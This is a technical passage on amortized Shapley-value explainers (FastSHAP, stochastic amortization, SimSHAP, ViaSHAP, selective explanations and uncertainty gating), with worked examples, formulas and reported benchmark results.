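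### FastSHAP: training without exact labels

The obvious way to train such a network is to compute exact Shapley values for many inputs and use them as labels, but that is the calculation we want to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, got around this with the least-squares form of the Shapley value. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each input. FastSHAP instead trains one network to minimize the same loss, averaged over inputs:

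$$\mathcal L_{\text{Fast}} = \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}A_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $v_x$ is the value function for input $x$, and $S$ is a random coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. A classifier has one value function and one set of attributions per class.

A training step takes an input and a few coalitions, evaluates $v_x$ for each, and adjusts the network so that its attributions add up to something closer to those values. No step requires the Shapley values. The three-feature game shows why the adjustments still lead to them. Suppose the network currently predicts (8, 4, 1), when the exact values are (7, 5, 1):

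| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of predicted attributions | 8 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| v | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Excess | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

On average, gradient descent lowers each attribution in proportion to the total excess of the coalitions that contain the feature. These totals are 11, 7 and 9. The attributions must keep summing to 13, so the part of the change common to all three features, 9, has no effect. The remaining change lowers feature 1's attribution by 2 units and raises feature 2's by 2 units, which moves the attributions directly toward the correct answer. A single random coalition gives a noisy estimate of this adjustment.

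This holds for any game. If the attributions satisfy efficiency, the identity between the regression loss and the distance from the exact values gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Fast}} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2H_{d-1}}\,\mathbb E_x\lVert A(x)-T(x)\rVert^2,\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}.$$

The constant is the loss that remains even with exact Shapley values, because $v$ is not additive. Minimizing FastSHAP's loss is therefore the same as minimizing the squared error, but it doesn't require computing the exact Shapley values. Covert and colleagues warn that the link between the loss and the squared error can weaken as the number of features grows. When efficiency is enforced, it weakens slowly, since the factor $2H_{d-1}$ grows only from 3 for three features to 11.7 for 196.

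Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible network returns exact Shapley values for almost every input from the data distribution. The result assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a network flexible enough to represent the target. A large network can approximate any continuous function, but Shapley values can change abruptly between nearby inputs if the explained model's output does, as with decision trees.

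FastSHAP's default value function avoids such jumps. It uses another neural network, trained to reproduce the model's predictions from partly masked inputs, to approximate the conditional rule for absent features. Training also takes less compute, because each coalition needs one prediction instead of an average over background rows. Any error in the masked-input network is an error in $v$ itself, so comparing the estimates with the exact Shapley values of $v$ does not detect it.

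### How FastSHAP enforces efficiency

A network's raw outputs rarely sum to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. FastSHAP removes the difference with the even correction that Chen and colleagues described for adaptive sampling:

$$A_i(x) \leftarrow A_i(x) + \frac1d\Bigl(v_x(D)-v_x(\emptyset)-\sum_j A_j(x)\Bigr).$$

In the example, a raw output of (6, 5, 0) sums to 11, which is 2 short of 13, so each attribution rises by 2/3 and the squared error falls from 2 to 0.67. The correction always reduces the squared error by the squared shortfall divided by $d$.

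Jethani and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for the shortfall to the training loss. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance to the exact values on two tabular datasets:

| Treatment of efficiency | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Correction during training and afterwards | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| The same, with a penalty | 0.0261 | 0.0320 |
| Correction only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
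| No correction | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

In theory, applying the correction only at the end should work just as well, because the efficiency constraint shifts every attribution in the best fit by the same amount. The large gap in practice must therefore come from training. One likely reason is that correcting every output removes a source of noise from the gradients.

The gradients are noisy because each one depends on a few random coalitions. FastSHAP reduces the noise by using many inputs per step and several coalitions per input, and by pairing each coalition with its complement, as in KernelSHAP. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per input for tabular data, and found that pairing improved accuracy on all four datasets whenever they used more than one coalition per input.

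### FastSHAP's measured accuracy and speed

On census, news and bankruptcy data with 12, 60 and 96 features, Jethani and colleagues counted the evaluations that sampling methods needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy on one input:

| Method | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with complement pairs | 250 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orders | 200 to 500 |

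The FastSHAP paper repeated the comparison on a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, using three value functions: the masked-input network, the marginal rule and a fixed baseline. The other methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations in each case, so FastSHAP's advantage does not depend on its default value function.

These results are from 2021. Leverage SHAP and Tree MSR have since reduced the error of sampled explanations at a given budget, so they would probably match FastSHAP with fewer evaluations. FastSHAP's accuracy is also limited, since sampling with more than a few hundred evaluations per input gives a more accurate explanation.

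Jethani and colleagues also tested FastSHAP on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP with the same value function took 460 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 586 on Imagenette. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 on Imagenette. Its total time, including training, is therefore lower than KernelSHAP's after at most about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Imagenette.

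No exact Shapley values were available for the images, so the methods were compared by how the classification changes as the top-ranked parts of an image are removed or added. Removing the most important parts changed the classification fastest with FastSHAP's rankings, while keeping only the most important parts preserved it best with KernelSHAP's. These tests measure how well a ranking identifies informative regions, but not how close either method came to the exact Shapley values.

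### Ordinary regression on noisy labels

FastSHAP needs its own loss function. Covert and colleagues showed that ordinary regression also works, even with very inaccurate labels. Their method, stochastic amortization, runs a sampling method that takes little compute once on each training input, then trains the network to minimize the squared distance between its predictions and the resulting estimates.

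Training on noisy Shapley estimates works because the errors in different labels tend to cancel. In the three-feature game, a label from one random order has an expected squared error of 22. Suppose 100 training inputs all have the exact values (7, 5, 1), each with its own one-order label. The network must give the same output for all of them, so its best prediction is the average label, which has an expected squared error of 0.22. Real inputs differ, but a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs averages their labels in much the same way.

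Let $\tilde T(x)$ be the label. Two quantities describe its error, averaged over inputs:

$$B=\mathbb E_x\bigl\lVert T(x)-\mathbb E[\tilde T(x)\mid x]\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad N=\mathbb E\bigl\lVert \tilde T(x)-\mathbb E[\tilde T(x)\mid x]\bigr\rVert^2.$$

$B$ measures the labels' bias and $N$ their variance. We want to minimize the exact loss $\mathcal L_{\text{exact}}=\mathbb E\lVert A(x)-T(x)\rVert^2$, but training minimizes the noisy loss $\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}=\mathbb E\lVert A(x)-\tilde T(x)\rVert^2$. The noisy loss separates into two parts:

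$$\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}=\mathbb E\bigl\lVert A(x)-\mathbb E[\tilde T(x)\mid x]\bigr\rVert^2+N.$$

The network cannot change $N$. It can only reduce the other part, so it moves towards the average label for each input. If the labels have no bias, that average is $T(x)$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{exact}}=\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}-N$. If they do have bias, the triangle inequality gives bounds on both sides:

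$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}-N}-\sqrt B\Bigr)^2\le\mathcal L_{\text{exact}}\le\Bigl(\sqrt{\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}-N}+\sqrt B\Bigr)^2.$$

Suppose $N=22$ and training has reduced the noisy loss to 22.25. With unbiased labels, the exact loss is 0.25, even though the network appears to fit its labels badly. With $B=4$, the exact loss is between 2.25 and 6.25, and further training moves it towards 4 rather than 0, because the network learns the bias as part of the explanation.

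The noisy loss alone does not show how accurate the network is, because $N$ is usually unknown. Two independent labels per input are enough to estimate $N$, which equals half their average squared distance. But both labels have the same bias, so comparing them does not help estimate $B$.

### How label variance slows training

Covert and colleagues also worked out how variance affects the speed of training in the simplest case, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They assume that the average label is a linear function of the input. After $n$ steps, a weighted average of the parameters, which favours later steps, satisfies

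$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}]-N\le\frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,\bigl(N_q+4\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_q)\,D^2\bigr)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,(n+1)}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over inputs, $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are its smallest and largest eigenvalues, and $D$ limits the size of the model's coefficients. The subscript $q$ marks averages that weight each input by its squared length, so $N_q$ is the label variance weighted toward large inputs.

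The label variance appears only in the numerator, so it makes the bound larger but doesn't stop it from falling to zero in proportion to $1/n$. If $N_q$ is as large as the term it is added to, the bound is twice what it would be with noiseless labels, and guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about twice as many steps.

The proof requires a new random input and label at every step. In the experiments, each training input has one fixed label that is reused throughout training. A flexible network can then memorize the errors in the labels instead of averaging them out. With a limited dataset, variance in the labels can therefore affect the final result as well as the speed of training.

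Zhang and colleagues trained a network on sampled labels for flowers in the Iris data. Its mean distance from the reference values was 0.577 when trained on 5 flowers and 0.033 when trained on all 120.

### Tests of stochastic amortization

In the image experiments, the network was much more accurate than the labels it learned from. Trained on KernelSHAP labels from 512 coalitions, it had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 coalitions, roughly 40 times as many. Permutation sampling gave similar results.

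Covert and colleagues then compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 coalitions to explain each image. The network used 2,257 coalitions for each training label and the remaining computation for up to 50 passes of training. The network had lower error for every dataset size from 250 images to about 10,000, and its advantage grew with the size of the dataset. For most sizes, it also had a clear advantage on images outside the training set.

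Amortization saves computation by sharing information between inputs, so it should save less when inputs have little in common. Experiments on valuing training examples give some evidence of this. On two tabular datasets, amortization helped only a little with 250 examples but a lot with 10,000. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and five samples per example, amortization raised the correlation with the reference values from 0.58 to 0.81.

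### Accurate labels that trained a poor network

SGD-Shapley is a sampling method that approaches the KernelSHAP solution through many small gradient steps instead of solving the regression directly. It had the lowest squared error of the three label sources that Covert and colleagues tested. Surprisingly, the network trained on its labels was less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures. The researchers attribute this to bias, which earlier work had found in SGD-Shapley.

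Bias explains why training did not help. If most of a label's error is bias, there is little variance to average away. But bias does not fully explain why the network did worse than its labels. A network that fit the average label perfectly would have an error of $B$, which is no larger than the labels' error of $B+N$. So the network must also have failed to fit the average label, perhaps because the bias varies between images in ways that are hard to predict.

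The squared error of the labels is the wrong guide for choosing a label source, because an unbiased method with a higher error can train a better network. Permutation sampling and Regression MSR with cross-fitting are both unbiased. KernelSHAP's labels also worked well, despite their small bias.

Covert and colleagues leave open whether many inaccurate labels are better than a few accurate ones. If the labels are unbiased and the total number of evaluations is fixed, halving the evaluations per label doubles both the variance of each label and the number of labels, so the variance of their average stays the same. But labelling more inputs also covers more of the data distribution, which favours many labels with fewer evaluations each.

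In a direct comparison, FastSHAP and stochastic amortization with permutation sampling had about the same error for the same amount of computation, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest budget.

### SimSHAP

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced SimSHAP, a network trained by ordinary regression on unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, as in stochastic amortization. The estimates come from new coalitions drawn at every training step, as in FastSHAP. Each estimate uses the version of maximum sample reuse (MSR) that returned (14.3, 14.3, −15.7) for the coalition {1, 2} in the three-feature game.

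Zhang and colleagues describe FastSHAP and SimSHAP as the same fitting problem with different distance measures. SimSHAP uses ordinary squared distance. FastSHAP's measure is, up to an overall scale, the squared distance plus a multiple of the squared sum of the errors. If the predictions satisfy efficiency, the errors sum to zero, so the extra term disappears and the two measures agree up to that scale.

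What still differs is the noise. SimSHAP's labels depend on the full value $v(S)$, as in MSR. FastSHAP's gradients depend on the difference between $v(S)$ and the sum that the network predicts, so the network acts as an additive surrogate and makes the gradients less noisy. We would therefore expect SimSHAP to need more training steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did need more passes through the data on tabular datasets. Each pass was faster, however, so the total training time in minutes was lower except on images:

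| Method | Census | News | Bankruptcy | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 11.1 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 97.5 |
| SimSHAP | 7.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 324.1 |

The two methods had similar accuracy on the tabular datasets. Once trained, SimSHAP was slightly faster because it does not adjust its predictions to satisfy the efficiency property. The values in each training label sum to exactly $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, but the predicted values do so only approximately.

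### Explaining text classifiers

With text, users often look only at the few words with the highest attributions. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found that these words often had little overlap between runs of a sampling method with different random seeds. The problem was worse for longer texts, and fixing it took thousands of model evaluations per text.

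Rankings are unstable when words have similar Shapley values. Suppose two words have values of 0.03 and 0.02, and a sampler estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sampler then puts them in the wrong order in about 36 percent of runs, and a long text has many such pairs.

Yang and colleagues trained a network on labels from large numbers of evaluations. A pretrained language encoder first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector $h_i(x)$, called an embedding, that also reflects the surrounding text. The same linear map then converts every embedding into an attribution:

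$$A_i(x)=w^\top h_i(x)+b.$$

The model applies the same linear map to each token's embedding, so it works for texts of any length. Because the map takes one embedding at a time, the encoder has to capture all interactions between words. The formula does not guarantee that the attributions sum to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.

On two text-classification datasets, Yang and colleagues reported accurate estimates at up to 60 times the speed of sampling methods. The network also gives the same explanation on every run, regardless of the seed, but that explanation can still rank the words in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues trained on labels that take a lot of compute, which looks less necessary since Covert and colleagues' 2024 results, though those were for images.

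### Tabular models that explain their own predictions

FastSHAP and similar methods explain an existing model. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson et al., 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a network that both makes predictions and explains them. It outputs an attribution for each feature and uses their sum to determine the prediction, so explanations take no extra computation.

Attributions can have the correct sum without being Shapley values. In the three-feature game, (13, 0, 0) has the same sum as (7, 5, 1). ViaSHAP is therefore trained with both a loss that penalizes wrong predictions and a least-squares loss on sampled coalitions, similar to FastSHAP's. The value function comes from ViaSHAP's own output on masked inputs, so the target changes during training.

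Alkhatib and colleagues reported that the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as leading methods for tabular data, and that its explanations were more accurate than FastSHAP's on both tabular data and images. The explanations are still approximate, because training reduces the coalition loss but doesn't eliminate the error. ViaSHAP also explains only its own predictions, so an auditor can't use it to explain a model already in use.

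A later extension applies the same design to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as part of their input and predict the remaining rows without further training. The extended model outputs predictions and explanations together. A user with a new dataset can therefore leave most of the training compute out of the break-even calculation, but the accuracy of the explanations depends on how closely the new table resembles those used in pretraining.

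### What an explainer can tell without querying the model

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) also relies on pretraining, but it explains a separate model without running it. The network is trained on synthetic datasets for which Shapley values are available. It then estimates attributions for a new model from a table of that model's inputs and predictions. This would help an outside reviewer who has a company's decisions but no access to its model.

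Such a table does not always determine the attributions. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. One model returns the first feature and another returns the second, so their predictions are identical for every row in the table. But under the marginal rule, the attributions at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second. Any explainer that is given only the table must produce the same attributions for both. If the two models are equally likely, its best estimate is (0.25, 0.25), which is wrong for each of them. A single query at (1, 0) would distinguish the two models.

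Under the conditional rule, (0.25, 0.25) is correct for both models. Conditional Shapley values depend only on predictions for inputs that occur, so a large enough table determines them in principle. Attributions computed without querying the model can therefore describe how the features relate to its recorded decisions, but they cannot establish which features it uses when several carry the same information, or how it would behave on inputs unlike those in the table. When the table is consistent with several answers, the estimate reflects which models were common in pretraining and provides no evidence about the model under review.

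### How amortized explainers fail

An amortized explainer's error for a given input is entirely systematic, because the trained network returns the same estimate every time. Running it again therefore does not reduce the error, whereas another round of sampling would make a sampling method's estimate more accurate.

That error can vary greatly between inputs. Training minimizes an average over the data distribution, so a network can do well overall while explaining unusual inputs badly. Suppose its squared error is 1 on 95 of 100 inputs and 25 on the other five. The average is 2.2, the same as for ten random orders in the three-feature game. The network is the better choice for the 95 ordinary inputs, but even a single random order, with an expected squared error of 22, would be slightly better for the other five. Using 22 orders would reduce that expected error to 1.

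Average error can also hide another kind of failure when attributions are much larger for some inputs than for others. Covert and colleagues found this with Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally, and with LIME, another attribution method based on regression. The squared error was dominated by a few inputs with very large attributions. The trained network had a lower squared error than the labels it was trained on, but it ranked the features within each input less accurately. Rescaling every label vector to the same length improved the rankings but increased the squared error. Shapley values varied less in scale across inputs, partly because the efficiency property ties their sum to the prediction.

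Querying the explained model more does not by itself improve the network's predictions. Training on new labels from those queries may improve the network in general, but it doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a particular input. The efficiency correction uses $v(D)$ and $v(\emptyset)$, but it removes only the part of the error common to all features. For example, if the exact values are (7, 5, 1) and the network predicts (9, 3, 1), the predictions already sum to the correct total of 13, so the correction changes nothing. Identifying such an input requires either fresh samples for it or a separate score that predicts the network's error.

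## Choosing which inputs get extra computation

A program can limit an amortized explainer's failures by keeping the explanations that are probably accurate and spending model evaluations only on the others. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, developed a method that handles each input $x$ in three steps:

1. Compute the amortized explanation $A(x)$ and an uncertainty score $s(x)$, a number that predicts how far $A(x)$ lies from the target $T(x)$.
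2. If the score is at or below a threshold, return $A(x)$.
3. Otherwise, run a Monte Carlo explainer and return a weighted average of its explanation $M(x)$ and $A(x)$.

In one example, a classifier labelled a lukewarm pizza review as negative. The target explanation highlighted the words "not amazing", but the amortized explainer missed them. Its mean squared error on this review was 0.31, nearly three times the dataset's average. The method depends on how well a score can identify such inputs before anyone has computed the target explanation.

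### The experiments

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two tabular and two text datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 12 | small neural network |
| UCI-News | whether an article gets more than 1,400 shares | 58 | small neural network |
| Yelp | whether a review is positive | one per token | BERT classifier |
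| Toxigen | whether a text is toxic | one per token | RoBERTa classifier |

They split 4,000 inputs from each dataset into 50 percent for training, 25 percent for calibration and 25 percent for testing. The labels for the amortized explainers came from permutation sampling with 12 orders. The tabular explainers were neural networks trained with Covert and colleagues' method, and the text explainers were linear maps from token embeddings, as in Yang and colleagues' work.

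The targets for the tabular data came from running KernelSHAP until it converged. The text targets came from KernelSHAP with a fixed number of evaluations, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues give as 8,192 in one place and 8,912 in another. The Yelp targets took 20 hours on one GPU, about 18 seconds per review, but probably still contain some sampling error. On Toxigen, permutation sampling with 50 orders takes about 6,000 evaluations, not far below the number used for the targets.

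### Deep uncertainty

The deep uncertainty score measures how much an explanation changes when we retrain the explainer. The program trains $k$ explainers $A^1,\dots,A^k$ with different random seeds and computes

$$s_{\text{deep}}(x)=\frac{1}{dk}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(A^1_i(x),\dots,A^k_i(x)\bigr).$$

This is the variance across explainers, averaged over the features and divided by $k$. Dividing by $k$ does not change the ranking of the inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 20 explainers.

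The score measures the variance across explainers but not any bias they share. In the three-feature game, where the exact values are (7, 5, 1), suppose half of the explainers predict (8, 4, 1) and the other half (6, 6, 1). Their average is exact, so the variance, which is 2 when summed over features, accounts for all of the error. If every explainer predicts (9, 3, 1), the variance is zero even though the squared error is 8.

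### Learned uncertainty

The learned uncertainty score comes from a second network trained to predict the amortized explainer's error directly. Ideally, its labels would be the distances between $A(x)$ and $T(x)$, but computing the targets takes too many evaluations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the distance to a Monte Carlo explanation instead:

$$s_{\text{learned}}=\arg\min_s\sum_{x}\Bigl[s(x)-\tfrac1d\lVert A(x)-M(x)\rVert^2\Bigr]^2.$$

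The sum is over the training inputs. In the experiments, the network had one hidden layer, three times as wide as its input. For text, the network's input was the average of the token embeddings.

These labels include the Monte Carlo explainer's own error. If $M(x)$ is unbiased and its error is independent of $A(x)$, then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert A(x)-M(x)\rVert^2=\lVert A(x)-T(x)\rVert^2+V(x),\qquad V(x)=\mathbb E\,\lVert M(x)-T(x)\rVert^2.$$

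In the three-feature game, the explanation (8, 4, 1) has a squared error of 2. Averaging over 12 random orders gives $V = 22/12$, or about 1.83, so the expected label is 3.83 before dividing by the number of features.

If $V(x)$ were the same for every input, it would raise all scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. When it varies, the extra computation can go to the wrong inputs. Suppose the amortized explanation has a squared error of 1 on the first input and 8 on the second, while $V$ is 20 on the first and 4 on the second. The expected labels are 21 and 12, so the first input gets the extra computation. Replacing its explanation with the Monte Carlo one would increase the expected error from 1 to 20, while the same replacement on the second input would have reduced it from 8 to 4. A weighted average of the two explanations can avoid much of this harm, but the evaluations still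 go to the input whose amortized explanation was already more accurate.

A simple correction is to subtract an estimate of $V(x)$ from each label. The sum of the attributions' squared standard errors is such an estimate. Merrick and Taly compute these standard errors from the samples already drawn, so the estimate requires no new model evaluations. The published learned score does not include this correction.

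Another problem is that the score and the amortized explainer use the same training inputs. If they also share Monte Carlo labels, the errors are no longer independent. An explainer that memorized its labels would have a distance of zero from them on every training input, so the score would predict zero error everywhere. Training the score on separate inputs would avoid this but leave fewer inputs for training the explainer.

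Learned uncertainty requires much less computation than deep uncertainty. It adds one small network to train and one pass through it per input. Deep uncertainty requires 20 training runs, although these can share one set of sampled labels, and 20 explainer passes per input.

### Coverage and the evaluation budget

Coverage, written $\alpha$, is the fraction of inputs that keep their amortized explanation. To set it, the program computes the score for every calibration input and chooses the smallest threshold that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed:

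$$t_\alpha=\min\bigl\{t:\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[s(x)\le t]\ge\alpha\bigr\}.$$

With 1,000 calibration inputs and 80 percent coverage, the threshold is the 800th smallest score. This step needs no targets, because the threshold controls how many inputs get extra computation rather than how accurate the other explanations are. Coverage on new inputs from the same distribution is typically within one or two percentage points of 80 percent.

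The right coverage depends on how many evaluations are available. Let $n$ be the number of evaluations for one Monte Carlo explanation, and let $N$ now stand for the average number allowed per input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues count one pass through the amortized explainer as one evaluation. A covered input then takes 1 evaluation and any other input takes $n+1$, so the average is

$$\alpha\cdot1+(1-\alpha)(n+1)=n+1-\alpha n.$$

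Setting this equal to $N$ gives the smallest coverage that stays within the budget:

$$\alpha=\frac{n+1-N}{n}.$$

UCI-Adult has 12 features, so 12 orders take $12\times12+1=145$ evaluations. An average budget of 30 evaluations therefore requires coverage of $116/145$, or 80 percent. UCI-News has 58 features, so 12 orders take 697 evaluations, and the same budget requires 95.8 percent coverage.

The budget can also be spread over more inputs. KernelSHAP with 32 coalitions needs only 9.4 percent coverage to stay within 30 evaluations, so about 91 percent of inputs could get a little sampling instead of 20 percent getting more. Concentrating the evaluations makes more sense when a few inputs account for most of the error and the score can identify them.

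This formula leaves out the computation needed for the score. If each of the 20 passes for deep uncertainty counts as one evaluation, only 10 of the 30 remain for sampling, and coverage on UCI-Adult must rise to 93 percent. But a pass through a small explainer may take much less computation than an evaluation of a large model. For text, $n$ also depends on length, so the formula needs the average $n$ for the inputs that exceed the threshold, and these inputs may be longer than average.

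### How well the scores predict error

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared both scores with the actual mean squared error of the amortized explanations:

| Correlation | Score | UCI-Adult | UCI-News | Yelp | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Deep | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Pearson | Learned | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Spearman | Deep | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Spearman | Learned | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

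Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores and errors follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is more relevant here, because the threshold depends only on how the inputs rank. On UCI-Adult, the two scores have almost the same Pearson correlation, but the learned score ranks the inputs better.

The learned score is much better on text and much worse on UCI-News. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not test why, but several features of the experiments may explain the difference. For text, the score's input comes from a pretrained language model, so 2,000 training examples may be enough to learn where the errors are large. On UCI-News, the network has to learn this from 58 raw features with the same number of examples. The tabular explainers are also more flexible than the linear text explainers and can fit more of the noise in their labels, which makes their error on the training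 inputs a poorer guide to their error on new ones.

Deep uncertainty has a disadvantage on text, where the explainer is a linear map fitted by least squares. This fit normally has a single best solution, so retraining with another seed should produce nearly the same explainer if training runs long enough. The explainers can then make the same errors because of the limits of a linear map.

The 0.89 on Toxigen may be somewhat too high as a measure of how well the score predicts the explainer's error. Both the text targets and the Monte Carlo explanations used to train the score contain sampling error. If both are noisier for the same texts, part of the 0.89 comes from predicting that noise.

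A more practical test is how much error remains among the covered inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report these results for 50 percent coverage:

| Dataset | Mean error, all inputs | Covered half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | 0.014 | below 0.003 | above 0.025 |
| UCI-News | 0.032 | below 0.025 | above 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | below 0.07 | above 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | below 0.007 | above 0.057 |

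The last column follows from the other two because the errors of the two halves must average to the overall error. On UCI-Adult and Toxigen, the error is at least eight times as large in the uncovered half as in the covered half. On UCI-News it is only about 1.6 times as large, so selection has much less effect there.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the scores with an oracle that ranks inputs by their actual error. No score can give a lower error at the same coverage, but the oracle requires the targets, so it is only a benchmark. The learned score came close to the oracle on both text datasets. On Yelp, selection reduced the error of the covered half by only a little over a third, and even a perfect score could do little better. A much lower error would require a more accurate explainer or lower coverage.

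Selecting inputs by squared error does not always find those with the best feature rankings. On UCI-Adult and Yelp, the oracle's low-error inputs also tended to have better rankings, but this was not consistently true on the other two datasets. Someone who mainly needs the rankings can train the learned score to predict rank correlation instead.

### Routing by the explained model's uncertainty

Another approach is to look at uncertainty in the prediction rather than in the explanation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from having too little training data of the relevant kind. They measure it by the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of the model:

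$$U(x)=\mathrm{Var}_j\bigl[f_j(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

In a random forest, the versions $f_j$ are the individual trees. For a neural network, Mikriukov and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model 50 times with different hidden units randomly switched off. For gradient-boosted trees, they train a separate random forest and use its uncertainty.

They propose two ways of using this score, which they call epistemic gating. If every input needs an explanation, uncertain inputs get a more thorough method and the others a faster one. If the budget is limited, the program explains only the inputs with low uncertainty and defers the rest. When it defers a fraction $\nu$ of inputs and measuring uncertainty takes $m$ evaluations, the computation relative to explaining every input is

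$$q=\frac mn+(1-\nu).$$

If the uncertainty estimate uses 50 dropout passes and the explanation method takes 5,000 evaluations, deferring half of the inputs gives $q=0.51$, so the estimate adds very little computation. But on UCI-Adult, 50 passes would add more than a third to a 145-evaluation explanation, and would alone exceed the average budget of 30 evaluations. With a random forest, the variance is available from the ordinary prediction.

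Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether the score predicts stability. They added random noise to an input and measured how well the new feature ranking matched the original, using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on pairs of features. For random forests explained with TreeSHAP, deferring the more uncertain half of the inputs raised average stability from 0.821 to 0.937 on a dataset of dry beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 on one of rice varieties, but only from 0.740 to 0.777 on wine quality. For a neural network explained with LIME, deferral slightly reduced stability on the wine data, from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weaker results on wine to smaller differences in uncertainty between inputs, which make the inputs harder to tell apart.

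Stability differs from accuracy. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so when its explanation is unstable, the target values themselves change with small changes in the input, and a longer computation would return the same explanation. The results therefore support deferring or flagging uncertain inputs more directly than they support giving them extra computation. Mikriukov and colleagues argue for sending these inputs to a more thorough method, but their experiments do not test whether doing so would improve the explanations. An amortized explainer may also have difficulty predicting target values that change abruptly. In that case, epistemic uncertainty would be a useful score for selective explanations, but this remains to be tested.

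They also found that removing the top-ranked features changed the prediction more for inputs with low uncertainty, and concluded that the explanations for those inputs were more faithful to the model. Part of this difference could arise even if every explanation were exact. Trees in a forest tend to disagree most when their average prediction is near the middle of its range. Such a prediction is often close to $v(\emptyset)$, so by efficiency its attributions sum to a small value, and removing features may have less effect.

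### When the inputs change

The threshold is fixed using the calibration data, so a later change in the inputs can alter both the amount of computation and the accuracy of the covered explanations. If 40 percent of inputs on UCI-Adult start to exceed a threshold set for 20 percent, the average rises from 30 evaluations to 59, which at least makes the change noticeable. It is more serious if the explanations become less accurate but the scores stay low, because the program then keeps returning bad explanations without exceeding its budget.

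Deep uncertainty may rise on unfamiliar inputs, since networks trained with different seeds often extrapolate differently. But it stays low if they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. It also doesn't rise if someone updates the explained model but not the explainers, because the explainers still agree on explanations of the old model.

The learned score is also a prediction from past data, so it can be wrong for the same inputs as the explainer. Its training does not ensure that it rises when an input is unlike the training data. For example, a score trained on short product reviews might predict a low error for a long legal document.

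Epistemic uncertainty increased as Mikriukov and colleagues added noise, and tended to increase under adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to alter the prediction. It was less reliable when they shuffled feature values between inputs, which creates unusual combinations of ordinary values. The random forest used for boosted trees can also give low uncertainty in regions where the boosted model behaves differently. Even an accurate measure of the model's uncertainty can miss errors in an amortized explainer, because a prediction with low uncertainty can still be difficult to explain.

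Spot checks can detect these failures. The program can compute fresh Monte Carlo explanations for a random 1 percent of the covered inputs, measure their squared distances from the amortized explanations, and subtract the estimated sampling variance. If the sampler is unbiased, the average result is an unbiased estimate of the current error among covered inputs. On UCI-Adult, with 80 percent coverage and 12 orders per check, the checks add about 1.2 evaluations per input on average.

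## Weighting an amortized and a Monte Carlo explanation

When an input's uncertainty score exceeds the threshold, the program already has an amortized explanation before it runs the Monte Carlo explainer. Returning only the Monte Carlo result would throw the first explanation away. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead return a weighted average of the two, which they call an explanation with initial guess:

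$$G(x)=\lambda(x)\,A(x)+\bigl(1-\lambda(x)\bigr)\,M(x).$$

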